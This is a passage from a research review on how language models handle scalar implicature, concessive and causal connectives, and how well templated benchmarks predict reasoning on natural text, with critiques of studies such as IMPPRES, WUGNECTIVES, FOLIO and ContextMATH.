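Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more pragmatic when the pragmatic answer was "yes" and less pragmatic when it was "no", so much of its apparent shift towards the pragmatic reading was a growing tendency to say "yes". GPT-5 also said "yes" more often when there was no speaker's sentence. That should have made it look more pragmatic, but it became more literal, which makes its shift towards the literal reading more convincing.

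The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4 with only the usual yes/no question, so its rise in pragmatic answers might also come from saying "yes" more often. Such a rise can be misleading. Magistral-Small was one of the four open models that moved towards the pragmatic reading, but its pragmatic answers fell by 53 points when "no" was the pragmatic answer. None of the four became more pragmatic in every format.

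The same check weakens the result for Qwen3-8B. With the reworded question, reasoning *raised* its rate of pragmatic answers by 22.7 points, from almost zero. The model answered "no" more often after reasoning on both versions, so a general tendency to answer "no" may explain part of the large drop in pragmatic answers on the usual question.

The three-way question avoids this problem by asking whether the second sentence must be true if the first is, may be true or false, or must be false. Of the 24 models that answered it on the larger set, 21 became more literal on "some" or "or". This question is about what follows from the sentence, not what the speaker believes. The literal answer is correct because "Some boys play" doesn't guarantee that "Not all boys play" is true, so more literal answers are an improvement, not just a different reading.

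### Is the literal answer a mistake?

Neither reading of "some" is a mistake when the yes/no question is about the speaker's beliefs. Someone who says "Some boys play" usually believes that not all of them do, but they may have seen only two of the boys and not know whether the others play. Kou and colleagues similarly argue that a test with a single correct answer can't distinguish a change of interpretation from a loss of ability.

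They don't follow this consistently, however. They propose a remedy, using the model's answer after its first 128 tokens of reasoning, and score it by counting the pragmatic reading as correct. By this measure, the remedy raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on "some" and "or" from 1.2% to 20.5%. If both readings are acceptable, the increase only shows a shift towards one of them. It would be an improvement if the speakers had meant "not all", but the items contain no evidence that they did.

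For some IMPPRES pairs, the literal answer is better even when the question is about the speaker. In one printed prompt, the speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the model has to say whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. "Yes" counts as the pragmatic answer because the pair's pragmatic label is "contradiction". But someone who thinks that all teenagers criticize Guy doesn't think it false that some do, and would only find "some" an odd choice of word. Two of the six kinds of target pair lead to questions like this.

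Averages over different kinds of pair can also hide opposite changes. In Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning lowered the pragmatic reading by 59.7 points when both sentences were negative, as with "none" and "not all", but raised it by 56.2 points when only the first was negative, as with "not all" and "some". The 13.7-point fall for "some" in the first table of results combines these changes.

### Other scales

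People draw some scalar implicatures much more readily than others, a pattern linguists call *scalar diversity*. "John ate some cookies" strongly suggests that he didn't eat all of them, while "The coffee is warm" only weakly suggests that it isn't hot. A test limited to "some" and "all" could therefore give a misleading picture of how a model handles scales in general.

In the experiments by Kou and colleagues, scales such as "good" and "excellent" didn't follow the pattern of "some" and "or". Reasoning made Qwen3-8B slightly more pragmatic on these scales, raising R from 4.9% to 10.4%, but made the smaller Qwen3-4B less pragmatic. The researchers had planned to compare the models' results for each scale with people's but didn't, so it is unclear whether the rise brought Qwen3-8B closer to human judgment.

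Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shows how much the testing method matters for such scales. Cho used GPT-4o to put each of 60 word pairs into 100 sentences, then tested small models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families in three ways. Cho asked the models whether "The soup is not hot" follows from "The soup is warm", asked them to choose whether "not hot" or "hot" follows, and compared the probabilities they assigned to the two continuations without asking for an answer.

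When asked to pick one of two sentences, the Qwen2 models often chose the pragmatic one nearly every time, but their probabilities rarely favoured it. Results from the two methods were only weakly correlated. The near-perfect scores are unsurprising because "warm" literally entails neither "hot" nor "not hot", so a literal reader has no correct option to choose. Only some combinations of model and method showed the gradual differences between scales that people show.

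### Do sentences from real use give the same results?

Reasoning helped most models with inferences that depend on context. For example, "I wore gloves" means "no" only as an answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" One can test whether the findings also hold for natural language by comparing the templates with text that people produced for their own purposes. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of datasets by Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), distinguishes datasets that researchers build by annotating existing text from those they build by expanding seeds, such as pairs of words on a scale, into sentences. IMPPRES is in the second group.

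The table shows the changes Kou and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B. For "some", a positive number means more "not all" readings. For the other inferences, it means higher accuracy.

| Inference | Source of the sentences | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" to "not all" | IMPPRES templates | −37.7 points |
| "Some" to "not all" | Recorded telephone conversations | −34.8 points |
| Presuppositions | IMPPRES templates | +22.2 points |
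| Presuppositions | NOPE, a corpus of natural examples | +9.9 points |
| Indirect answers | Circa, a collection of short exchanges | +17.5 points |
| Conversational implicatures | Recorded telephone conversations | +2.7 points |

The telephone conversations come from the Switchboard corpus. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) includes 46 Switchboard sentences with "some" in its dataset, ImplicatureX. For one about places that "really nail them for tax", the model has to say whether "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is a true interpretation.

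Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted all of these interpretations. In the original study, it accepted 80% after up to 512 tokens of reasoning, while Qwen3-14B fell from 89% to 59%, GPT-5.2 fell from 80% to 67%, and Qwen3-4B stayed at 100%. When Kou and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason without a limit, it accepted 65%. Reasoning mostly lowered acceptance, as it did with templates, but the starting level was very different. Before reasoning, Qwen3-8B took "some" as "not all" in only 38.8% of the templated items. The questions also differed, so the more natural sentences may not be the cause of this difference.

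The Switchboard scores may not measure understanding of "some". Two large models accepted all these interpretations even without seeing the speaker's words, presumably because "some, but not all" is a safe guess about most things. The human score of 100% also doesn't mean that every person drew every inference. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted an implicature as recognized if its average rating was above the raters' usual level, and experts had already removed or replaced doubtful items.

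Natural examples of presupposition support the result from templates. Kou and colleagues tested 14 models on NOPE, a set of natural examples that Parrish and colleagues released in 2021, and all 14 improved with reasoning. The gains ranged from 3 to 24 points, and only one was small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3-8B gained less than half as much on NOPE as on IMPPRES, but the two datasets may cover different kinds of presupposition.

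Implicatures in natural conversation are the main exception. In one of the 50 Switchboard examples, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", implying that they play golf near their home. People recognized 78% of these implicatures. Qwen3-8B recognized 36% without reasoning and 39% with it. In the original study, reasoning helped only the smallest Qwen3 model. Qwen3-4B fell from 78% to 46%, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 44%. The improvement on short exchanges like those in Circa doesn't seem to extend to longer, messier conversations.

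The wording of the question may be partly responsible, because models judge whether an interpretation is true in ImplicatureX, but what the speaker meant in the other tests. Kou and colleagues predicted that asking about truth would make reasoning models reject more implicatures, but they didn't test this. Within ImplicatureX, where the wording is constant, GPT-5.2's score rose with reasoning from 67% to 74% on synthetic exchanges but fell from 50% to 46% on natural ones. There were only 50 natural examples, so the fall is a difference of two items.

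Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, used 198 sentences from the British National Corpus, such as "Some information should be secret". They used BERT and GPT-2 to convert each sentence, a version with "not all" and a version with "possibly all" into lists of numbers. The original's numbers were closer to those of the "not all" version for 170 sentences with BERT and 145 with GPT-2. This fits BERT's mostly pragmatic answers on IMPPRES, but the evidence is weak because neither model was answering a question and "possibly all" is an unusual phrase. Cho and Kim also took the sentences out of their original texts, so only the wording is natural.

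### Other unstated meanings of "or"

"Or" can suggest more than "not both". In *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on several of these other inferences. They converted picture experiments into text. A character sees three open boxes and a closed "mystery box", and knows the mystery box has the same contents as one of the open ones. Suppose every open box contains one yellow ball and nothing else.

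| Sentence | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| It is possible that the mystery box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball | Each colour is possible |
| The mystery box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball | The speaker doesn't know which, and each is possible |
| Every visible box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball | Some boxes contain yellow and some contain blue |
| It is possible that the mystery box contains a yellow ball | It is not certain |

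All four sentences are literally true, but the inferences they suggest are all false. People judged each sentence "good" or "bad", so the share of "bad" answers shows how many drew the inference. People drew it more readily from the sentences with "or" than from the last one, which tests an ordinary scalar implicature. Some linguists had explained all of these inferences the same way, and this difference counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

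In another arrangement, only one of the second sentence's two suggestions is true. If one open box has a blue ball as well as a yellow one, the speaker knows that the mystery box contains a yellow ball, and it may also contain a blue one. People accepted the sentence more often in this situation than when a blue ball was impossible. They can therefore infer that each colour is possible without inferring that the speaker is unsure about both.

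Tsvilodub and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier, and examined the five that did best on control sentences with a clear answer. Four of the five also accepted the sentence more often when blue was possible. Llama 2 70B and an instruction-trained version of Mixtral drew the inferences with "or" but not the ordinary scalar implicature, much as people tended to. But when the researchers included the control sentences, Llama 2's answers for the first sentence in the table were unrelated to people's. GPT-3.5 fit the human answers best overall, accounting for 68% of their variation.

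These models answered without reasoning at length, and Kou and colleagues measured only the "not both" inference. Nobody has yet shown whether reasoning also makes models drop the other inferences people draw from "or". The inference that each colour is possible is an interesting case, because people draw it so readily that some linguists don't consider it an implicature.

### What "Some boys play" leaves out

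The mystery-box sentences also come from templates, but the reader can work out what each speaker knows, whereas "Some boys play" has no particular speaker. A listener infers "not all" only if the speaker would have known and said so had all the boys been playing. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios that vary what the speaker knows, and experts judged 24 of them. The experts found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked every object, and acceptable whenever the speaker had checked only some of the objects.

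Most of the models made little use of information about what the speaker knew. After reasoning, Qwen3-32B was only 4 points more likely to take the pragmatic reading when the speaker knew everything than when the speaker didn't. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap fell from 84 points at low reasoning effort to 62.5 at high effort. More reasoning made the speaker's knowledge affect this model's answers less, even though that knowledge matters for the correct interpretation. This is stronger evidence of a problem than a literal answer to a sentence without context.

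The sentence also has no *question under discussion*, the question that a remark is meant to answer. In Cho and Kim's example, "Some students passed" clearly means that not all did if it answers "Did all students pass the exam?", but it leaves open whether all of them passed if the question is "Did any students pass?" In their experiment, changing "all" to "any" in the question did not affect BERT and made only a small difference to GPT-2. Both models are far too old to represent current ones.

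For the same reason, what "some" implies depends on the purpose of the conversation. If a programmer asks whether a new version is ready for release and a colleague replies "Some of the tests failed", one failure is enough to answer the question, so the programmer has no reason to infer that other tests passed. If the programmer wants to know how much work is left, the same reply suggests that other tests did pass.

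When a test sentence has no context, a model has to work out for itself why someone would say it, and it may treat the item as a logic exercise. An experiment by Kou and colleagues is consistent with this. When they began Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, the model read "some" pragmatically, as "some but not all", in 44.9% of the items, compared with 1.3% after ordinary reasoning and 39.7% without reasoning. With a neutral opening sentence of the same length, the rate was only 11.5%. The effect was smaller in the two older models they tried.

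A template could easily supply the missing context by putting either "Did all the boys play?" or "Did any boys play?" before the sentence, and stating either that the speaker watched every boy or that the speaker saw only a few. A model that gave the same answer, literal or pragmatic, in all four versions would not be using the context.

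## What do invented words reveal about "because" and "although"?

Tests with invented words show that small and medium-sized models can often use "because" to work out a fact about an unfamiliar thing, but can't reliably do the same with "although". This result is limited mainly because none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and because the answer key marks some likely inferences as certain.

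### Filling in a missing connective

Researchers first tested models on discourse connectives by deleting one from a text and having the model fill the gap. *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (Pandia, Cong and Ettinger, 2021) did this with 17,476 passages from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of texts with labelled connectives. Eight models related to BERT picked the original connective from 66 words between 42% and 66% of the time.

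A model can do well on this task without knowing much about connectives. In "The road was icy, ___ the car skidded", knowing that ice makes cars skid is enough to choose "so". Guessing a common word also helps. The BERT and RoBERTa models often chose "and". They were right on 73% to 79% of the passages in which one clause adds to another, but on only 20% to 34% of those that needed a word like "so" or "therefore".

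Pandia and colleagues adapted 30 pairs of passages from an experiment on human readers. In one pair, Mr Brown needs new glasses and new shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. If he then heads for the optician, the missing word is causal, such as "therefore". If he heads for the shoe shop, it is *concessive*, such as "however", because that is unexpected. The two versions are otherwise almost identical.

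A model that chose between the two types at random would get both versions right 25% of the time. Seven of the eight models got both right 10% of the time or less, and the best did so 30% of the time. The smallest model got 90% of the concessive versions right but 10% of the causal ones. Paired scoring exposes this answer bias. These models are now very old.

### Learning about wugs from a connective

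Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Wugnectives*, reversed the task. Their models see the connective and have to infer a fact about something with an invented name. The dataset, WUGNECTIVES, first appeared in October 2025. It has 740 utterances, each in 12 prompt forms, which gives 8,880 items. They cover 41 connectives and fall into three families:

- *Preference*: "Although I hate islands, I prefer wugsville to daxburgh." The model has to infer that Wugsville is an island.
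- *Instantiation*: "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice." The model has to infer that daxes are wugs.
- *Time*: "Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened." The model has to infer that Wugfest started first.

In each prompt, a named person says the sentence and a question follows. The questions in the first two families are yes/no, and those in the third are about which event started first. Guessing scores 50% in all three.

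The preference family includes both "because" and "although", as in these two sentences:

- Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes.
- Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes.

Brubaker and colleagues take both to entail that wugs are leafy vegetables. With "because", a love of leafy vegetables explains the preference if wugs are leafy vegetables and daxes aren't. The reasoning for "although" takes more steps:

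1. The speaker hates leafy vegetables but prefers wugs to daxes.
2. "Although" signals that, given this hatred, one would expect the opposite preference.
3. One would expect it if wugs were leafy vegetables and daxes weren't.
4. So wugs are leafy vegetables.

Swapping "love" and "hate" reverses both inferences. The table shows all four combinations and the answers of an imaginary model that treats "although" like "because".

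| Sentence begins | Are wugs leafy vegetables? | Answer if "although" meant "because" |
|---|---|---|
| Because I love leafy vegetables… | Yes | Yes |
| Because I hate leafy vegetables… | No | No |
| Although I love leafy vegetables… | No | Yes |
| Although I hate leafy vegetables… | Yes | No |

The imaginary model gets every "although" sentence wrong, so it would score 0% on them, not 50%. The table also shows that the original two sentences differ in two words, not one. A model might fail the second because of "hate" rather than "although". Scores for each of the four combinations would show which word causes the errors.

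### What the 17 models could infer

The 17 models came from the Qwen-2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 families and had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Sixteen answered immediately, and one, here called Qwen2.5-DS, reasoned first. Qwen2.5-DS is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model further trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek R1.

| Relation | Typical connective | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | because | 13 models at least 5 points above chance on both types tested; only Qwen2.5-DS above 75% on both |
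| Example | for example | Most models near chance; Qwen2.5-DS best, at 82% |
| Time | before, once | Very uneven; Qwen2.5-DS and some larger models more consistent |
| Concession | although | All 17 models near chance |

The models failed on concession whether the connective introduces the expectation, as "although" does, or the clause that contradicts it, as "but" does. They did worst on sentences that begin with "although" or "even though", where accuracy was often below 50%. This would happen if they sometimes read "although" as "because", though Brubaker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

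Reasoning seemed to help with everything except concession. Qwen2.5-DS was an estimated 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate overall than the two other versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model. But this is only one model, and the gain could come from its extra training or from working through each question before answering. Kou and colleagues separated these two effects for "some", but nobody has done so for "although".

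Brubaker and colleagues found no clear benefit from model size. They estimated that accuracy rose by 0.8 points per billion parameters, or about 11 points between the smallest and largest models. The gain was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful one. How often a connective appears in ordinary text didn't predict accuracy either. Models averaged 63% on "for example" and 53% on "for instance", although both are common and mean the same thing.

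Models of similar size do much better with contrast when the subject is familiar. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) had two models choose "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "Lena studied hard, yet she was ___ to pass the exam." The right answer doesn't depend on the connective alone, since it is "unable" in this sentence but "able" after "She breaks rules, yet she was". Without solved examples, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.96 and a Mistral model with 7 billion scored 0.80 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

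Bhattacharyya and Wein also checked that the models were using the connective. They replaced part of a model's internal activity at the word "yet" with its activity at "so" in the matching sentence. In some early and middle layers, this changed the answer.

So these models can use "yet" to reverse a familiar expectation, such as that people who study pass exams. There are no familiar expectations about wugs, so the models must infer from the connective what the speaker expected. This inference may be harder, but the comparison can't establish that because the two tests also use different connectives and question formats.

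### When the first-named event is usually right

Brubaker and colleagues balanced the invented names, so a model that simply preferred "Wugfest" to "Daxday" would score 50% on the questions about time. The order of the events was harder to balance, because ten of the 12 connectives in the "before" class can stand only between the two events, with the earlier event first, as in "Wugfest occurred. Thereafter, Daxday took place." The other two, "before" and "even before", can also open the sentence.

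As a result, always choosing the first-named event scores 92.5% on the "before" class. It scores 56.4% on the "after" class, whose connectives can mostly go in either position. A model with no understanding of time words could average 74% over the two classes this way. Brubaker and colleagues report this shortcut but did not determine whether any model used it. High scores on the "after" class are better evidence of understanding, and so would be high scores on only the "before" items where the shortcut fails, as in the rescoring for JustLogic.

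The "after" class has a different problem. It includes "even though", on which the five best models did much worse than on the rest of the class. Brubaker and colleagues see this as the weakness on concession carrying over to time, but the "after" label is doubtful for this connective. "The concert took place even though a storm occurred" doesn't show which started first, because the storm may have started halfway through the concert.

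### Replacing the wugs with kale

In a second experiment, Brubaker and colleagues used real things in the preference and instantiation families. For each property, such as being a leafy vegetable, they listed things that have it (kale) and things that lack it (asparagus). A sentence built from this list might be "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer kale to asparagus", followed by a question about whether kale is a leafy vegetable.

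Accuracy rose, and larger models now did better than smaller ones. The sentence pattern and the yes/no format were therefore not too difficult in themselves. But the models may not have understood "although" any better, because a model can answer that kale is a leafy vegetable without relying on the sentence. Larger models have learned more facts, which would explain why size began to matter.

The contrast is still useful because the real-word version alone would have suggested that models learn to handle connectives as they get larger, and the results with invented words remove most of the evidence for that. Two further checks would strengthen the case. Asking whether kale is a leafy vegetable, with no sentence before the question, would measure how much of the score comes from knowledge. Testing sentences that contradict the facts, such as "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer asparagus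 to kale", would set logic against belief, much as the syllogism experiments did.

### Does "although" entail anything about wugs?

The claim that these sentences entail facts about wugs is too strong, as Brubaker and colleagues partly concede. "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York" suggests that Austin has no tall buildings. But the speaker can add that Austin does have some, just fewer than New York, so the suggestion is only an implicature.

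They try to avoid this by using properties that a thing either has or lacks, such as being an island, but they accept that it is debatable whether any property is so clear-cut. Their list for the second experiment counts Oxford as a college town but not London, even though London has many universities.

Even a clear-cut property doesn't guarantee an entailment. "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer vegetarian restaurants to steakhouses" makes sense, even though vegetarian restaurants are not leafy vegetables. So does "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer vegetarian restaurants to steakhouses." A reader who doesn't know what wugs are can't rule out that they are restaurants. The weak point in the four-step argument above is its last step, which treats one possible explanation of the speaker's expectation as the only one.

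Research on "but", which can also be concessive, supports treating such inferences separately. Toosarvandani (2014), in *Contrast and the structure of discourse*, discusses the sentence "The player is tall, but agile", which implies that tall players are usually not agile. This implication can be false while the sentence is true, so it isn't an ordinary entailment. But a speaker can't comfortably cancel it by adding that there was no reason to expect a tall player to be clumsy, so it isn't an ordinary implicature either.

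The expectation can also be indirect. In "We were hungry, but the restaurants were closed", hunger is a reason to expect that the speakers ate, not that the restaurants were open, and the second clause implies that they didn't eat. Toosarvandani adds that some uses of "but" involve no expectation at all, such as "John is tall, but Bill is short". A model that has learned these uses may reasonably be less confident in a conclusion about wugs drawn from a single sentence.

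These doubts can't explain the whole gap between "because" and "although", since the restaurant example works with both and most models still did better than chance on "because". But "although" has an extra reading. A person forced to choose between two leafy vegetables might say "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer kale to spinach." On this reading of the sentence about wugs, daxes could be leafy vegetables too.

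Some of the 12 prompt forms ask whether the sentence "suggests" the inference, and others ask whether "we can conclude" it. A careful reader could answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Comparing scores on the two wordings would show whether models make this distinction.

Human answers would help even more, but Brubaker and colleagues report none. People don't always give the answer researchers expect. According to *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), an earlier comparison of people and models on short statements overestimated how well people did. Questions that invited a reasonable but unstated inference were especially hard for both people and weaker models. If people also split evenly on wugs and "although", we could infer little about a model's competence from its 50% score.

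Collecting such answers should be feasible. *The online processing of causal and concessive discourse connectives* (Köhne-Fuetterer, Drenhaus et al., 2021) reports three experiments that used eye movements and electrical brain responses to study how people process these connectives in German and English. For WUGNECTIVES, a simple questionnaire with "can't tell" as a third answer would be enough.

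### Larger models and natural text

Nobody seems to have published WUGNECTIVES results for models with more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether current systems still fail on "although". Results for smaller models are a poor guide. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) write that only the largest models had previously understood rare expressions such as "let alone". "Although" is much more common, but understanding it may also depend on model size.

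*BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) tests whether larger models can identify which of several functions "otherwise" has in a sentence. GPT-5-mini with high reasoning effort got 35.5% right when it was given only the names of the functions, and 71.8% when it was also given a definition and an example of each. Many of its errors in the first version probably came from not knowing what the names meant, a problem that the plain questions in WUGNECTIVES avoid.

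*DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) uses natural documents in 12 languages. In one task, the model is given two parts of a document and chooses which of 17 relations, such as cause, concession or contrast, links them. In another, it supplies a connective that the writer left out, much as in the older gap-filling tests. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy on the English versions.

| Task | No solved examples | With solved examples |
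|---|---|---|
| Naming the relation | 45.8% | 40.2% |
| Supplying the unwritten connective | 21.2% | 24.4% |

DiscoTrack includes a small human comparison, which WUGNECTIVES lacks. Two people solved 30 English examples of each task and did better than every model on every task. They did worst at supplying connectives, where Bu and colleagues consider the right answer partly subjective. The relation labels are also fine-grained, and GPT-5 most often confused cause and explanation, both of which "because" can express. When someone says that Kim fell because Mary pushed her, the push is the cause of the fall, but when someone says that a hat will fit because they have owned one like it, they are giving a reason to believe that it will fit.

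Scores on such tasks, whether high or low, don't show whether a model understands connectives. In one DiscoTrack passage, the boom in sisal (a plant fibre) ended and the city of Mérida became sleepier. The gold label is "causal", but the only connective is "and", so a reader has to know that a city may decline when its main trade does. Replacing "sisal" and "Mérida" with invented names wouldn't remove the clue to this relation, which is the word "boom". WUGNECTIVES avoids most such clues by using very simple sentences, though models still need to understand "love", "hate" and "prefer".

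## How well does a templated score predict reasoning in ordinary use?

A templated score is a rough guide at best, and it usually overstates how well a model will reason in ordinary use. Models get fewer problems right when researchers put the same problems into a story or a conversation, and accuracy falls much more for some models than for others. But hardly anyone has tested directly how well templated scores predict ordinary use, by giving many models both a templated test and a set of real questions with checked answers. The best available evidence comes from logic problems written by people, from mathematics and from travel enquiries.

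### Realistic tests and diagnostic tests

De Vries and colleagues judge ecological validity by how researchers collect their data. In their ideal procedure, researchers first find people who need help with some task. These people type requests to what looks like a machine, while a human "wizard" carries out the requests. The researchers then train a system on the recorded conversations and ask people from the same group how satisfied they are with it. De Vries and colleagues name five common departures from this procedure: generated language, artificial tasks, workers who are not the intended users, scripts that tell people what to ask for, and interfaces that allow only one question. A templated logic test has all of these except scripts, which do not apply because no people take part in the test.

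Such conversations are expensive to collect, so de Vries and colleagues suggest starting with realistic test data. Researchers could keep training on generated text and use a small realistic test set to measure ecological validity by checking whether the results carry over.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine the *construct validity* of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about an ability, such as reasoning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only constructed tasks. Only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% included a comparison of results with a more realistic setting. Templated logic tests are fairly typical in these respects.

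A test can have construct validity without resembling real use. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring only the intended ability, for example by testing separately for any background knowledge required. Realistic questions seldom allow this. If a model misreads a tenancy agreement, the cause could be the legal vocabulary, the length of the document or a mistake about "unless". A templated test can check "unless" by itself, much as an optician's chart can show whether someone's trouble with reading comes from their eyes, even though it looks nothing like what people normally read.

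This defence supports narrow claims, such as that a model treats "if" as "only if" in short sentences, but not the claim that a model with a high score reasons well in general. A low score doesn't show that a model reasons badly in general either. Language models in 2026 write long mathematical proofs that pass line-by-line checks by computer, so a low score on a short templated problem needs an explanation other than a general inability to deduce. The optician's chart is useful only because people who fail it have trouble seeing other things, and a logic test needs similar evidence that its scores are linked to reasoning elsewhere.

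*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes evidence that would help answer this question. Scores on different tests of one ability should rise and fall together (*convergent validity*) and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If templated tests measure logical reasoning, they should rank models in much the same order as logic problems written by people do.

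### FOLIO, a test written by people

*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) is a widely used source of such problems. The paper reports that computer science students and researchers spent 980 hours on its 487 sets of premises and roughly 1,430 conclusions, with a formula for every sentence. One problem lists the six types of wild turkey and states that Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey", which names the sixth type, is therefore labeled True, while "Joey is a wild turkey" is labeled Unknown.

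FOLIO is much more natural than a templated test, but only slightly closer to real use. It has a vocabulary of 4,351 words, compared with 101 in RuleTaker. But its writers followed rules against ambiguity, which Han and colleagues admit limited the variety of the language, and they added common-sense premises wherever a proof needed them. Its problems, such as working out what kind of turkey Tom was, were also not ones that anyone needed to solve.

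The test also measures a skill that most people have to learn. Computer science students who knew formal logic got 96% right. High school and community college students got 62%, about the same as GPT-4's 64% at the time.

FOLIO's answers are less reliable than those of a well-built generator. *LINC* (2023) reports errors in 22 of the 204 problems in the validation set, which researchers often use because the test set wasn't public. In eight of the 22, the label contradicted the formulas. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports mistakes in the training set too.

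In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked the validation set by hand and found that 42.5% of the 275 entries they reviewed had a wrong formula and 17.8% had an ambiguous sentence. They also corrected 17 labels, which they report as 8.4% of the dataset. That percentage matches the 203 validation problems in the original paper, not the 275 entries.

A wrong formula does no harm if a model reads only the English and the label is right, but it matters when researchers score translations into logic. Gemma 4 31B got 51% of its translations right when scored against the original formulas, and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B got about 48% each. Correcting the formulas and symbols raised the scores to 74%, 62% and 59%, and widened Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini from about 3 points to 12.

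Wrong labels also limit how high a score can go. With 17 of 203 labels wrong, a perfect reasoner would score 91.6%. Because the set is small, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

### Do models rank alike?

FOLIO allows a small comparison between handwritten and templated problems. For 304 sets of premises, people wrote the problem from scratch on a topic from a random Wikipedia page. For the other 183, a program chained syllogisms into an abstract template, and people then chose the subject and wrote the English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each part of the test set.

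| Model | Written from scratch | Generated skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on FOLIO | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4 | 75.4 | 53.1 |

RoBERTa came last on the problems written from scratch and first on those with generated skeletons. Han and colleagues suggest that it had learned some of the recurring logical patterns during training that the GPT models had not had. The problems with generated skeletons also need more premises, usually five to eight instead of one to five. People wrote the English in both parts, so the reversal has more to do with the logic and the training than with naturalness. The percentages imply only about 110 questions in each part, so RoBERTa's 10-point lead over GPT-4 could be chance.

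GPT-4 translated the problems with generated skeletons better than the others. A solver reached the right label from 68% of its translations of these problems, compared with 59% for the rest. These problems were nevertheless harder to solve, so difficulty in reading is separate from difficulty in reasoning.

These models are now old, and no published study seems to rank many current models on both FOLIO and a templated test such as QMFOL. For unstated meaning, the natural examples in NOPE supported the results from templates, while those in ImplicatureX only partly supported them.

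### Valid questions that are too easy

A language model writes the English for several newer tests, including QMFOL and ProverQA. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) studies what happens when a model writes the questions too. It uses two reading tests written by people, CondaQA, which is about negation, and DROP, which is about quantities. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile", and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. In an edited version, the guitar burns too, which reverses the answer. CondaQA groups such versions, and a model passes a group only if it answers correctly for every version.

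GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions and edits for CondaQA and DROP, following instructions that the researchers revised over several rounds. Under the original guidelines, 73% of its CondaQA questions and 89% of its DROP questions were valid. Sixteen language researchers compared human-written and generated items and often preferred the generated ones.

Gill and colleagues then tested five models on valid items only. The table gives the average scores of the five.

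| Test | Written by people | Written by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| CondaQA, single questions | 74% | 81% |
| CondaQA, complete groups | 42% | 44% |
| DROP, single questions (with partial credit) | 61% | 82% |
| DROP, question pairs | 34% | 53% |

The generated versions were easier, especially for DROP. That is partly because DROP's human writers had to produce questions that an older model couldn't answer, and GPT-4 Turbo did not have to. The researchers also discarded generated questions on which fewer than two of three people agreed, which may have removed some of the harder ones. Still, a check that confirms each label, like the one in QMFOL, would not detect a loss of difficulty.

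All five models kept their rank on single DROP questions between the human and generated versions, but the order changed on CondaQA. There, GPT-4o moved from last to first on single questions, and Llama 3.3 70B moved from first to last on complete groups. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human ones, even for comparing models. Chance may explain some of the movement, since the models' CondaQA scores were close and, judging by the percentages, each version had only about 44 groups.

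### Competition mathematics as stories

Turning 2-SAT problems into detective, spy and heist stories lowered models' scores by about 25 points. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in mathematics. Their benchmark, ContextMATH, rewrites problems from AIME, an American high school competition, and from the MATH-500 collection. One version moves every condition of the problem into a story. Another also hides some of the conditions. For example, instead of giving the number of indicator lights (25), it may give the number of different pairs they form (300).

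Accuracy was 13 points lower on the plain stories than on the original problems, for both open and proprietary models. With hidden conditions, the drop was 34 points for open models and 20 for proprietary ones. GPT-5 solved 54 of 60 AIME problems in their original form, 49 as stories and 44 with hidden conditions. The plain stories are the fairer comparison because uncovering a hidden condition takes extra work.

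Cao and colleagues attribute most of the errors to *formulation*, the step of working out which mathematical problem the story contains. They used GPT-5 to classify the mistakes of three models, and about 80% were formulation errors. They also asked models to write down the underlying problem. GPT-5 did this correctly 81% of the time, and in those cases it got the right answer 83% of the time, so reasoning errors remained even when the model had understood the story.

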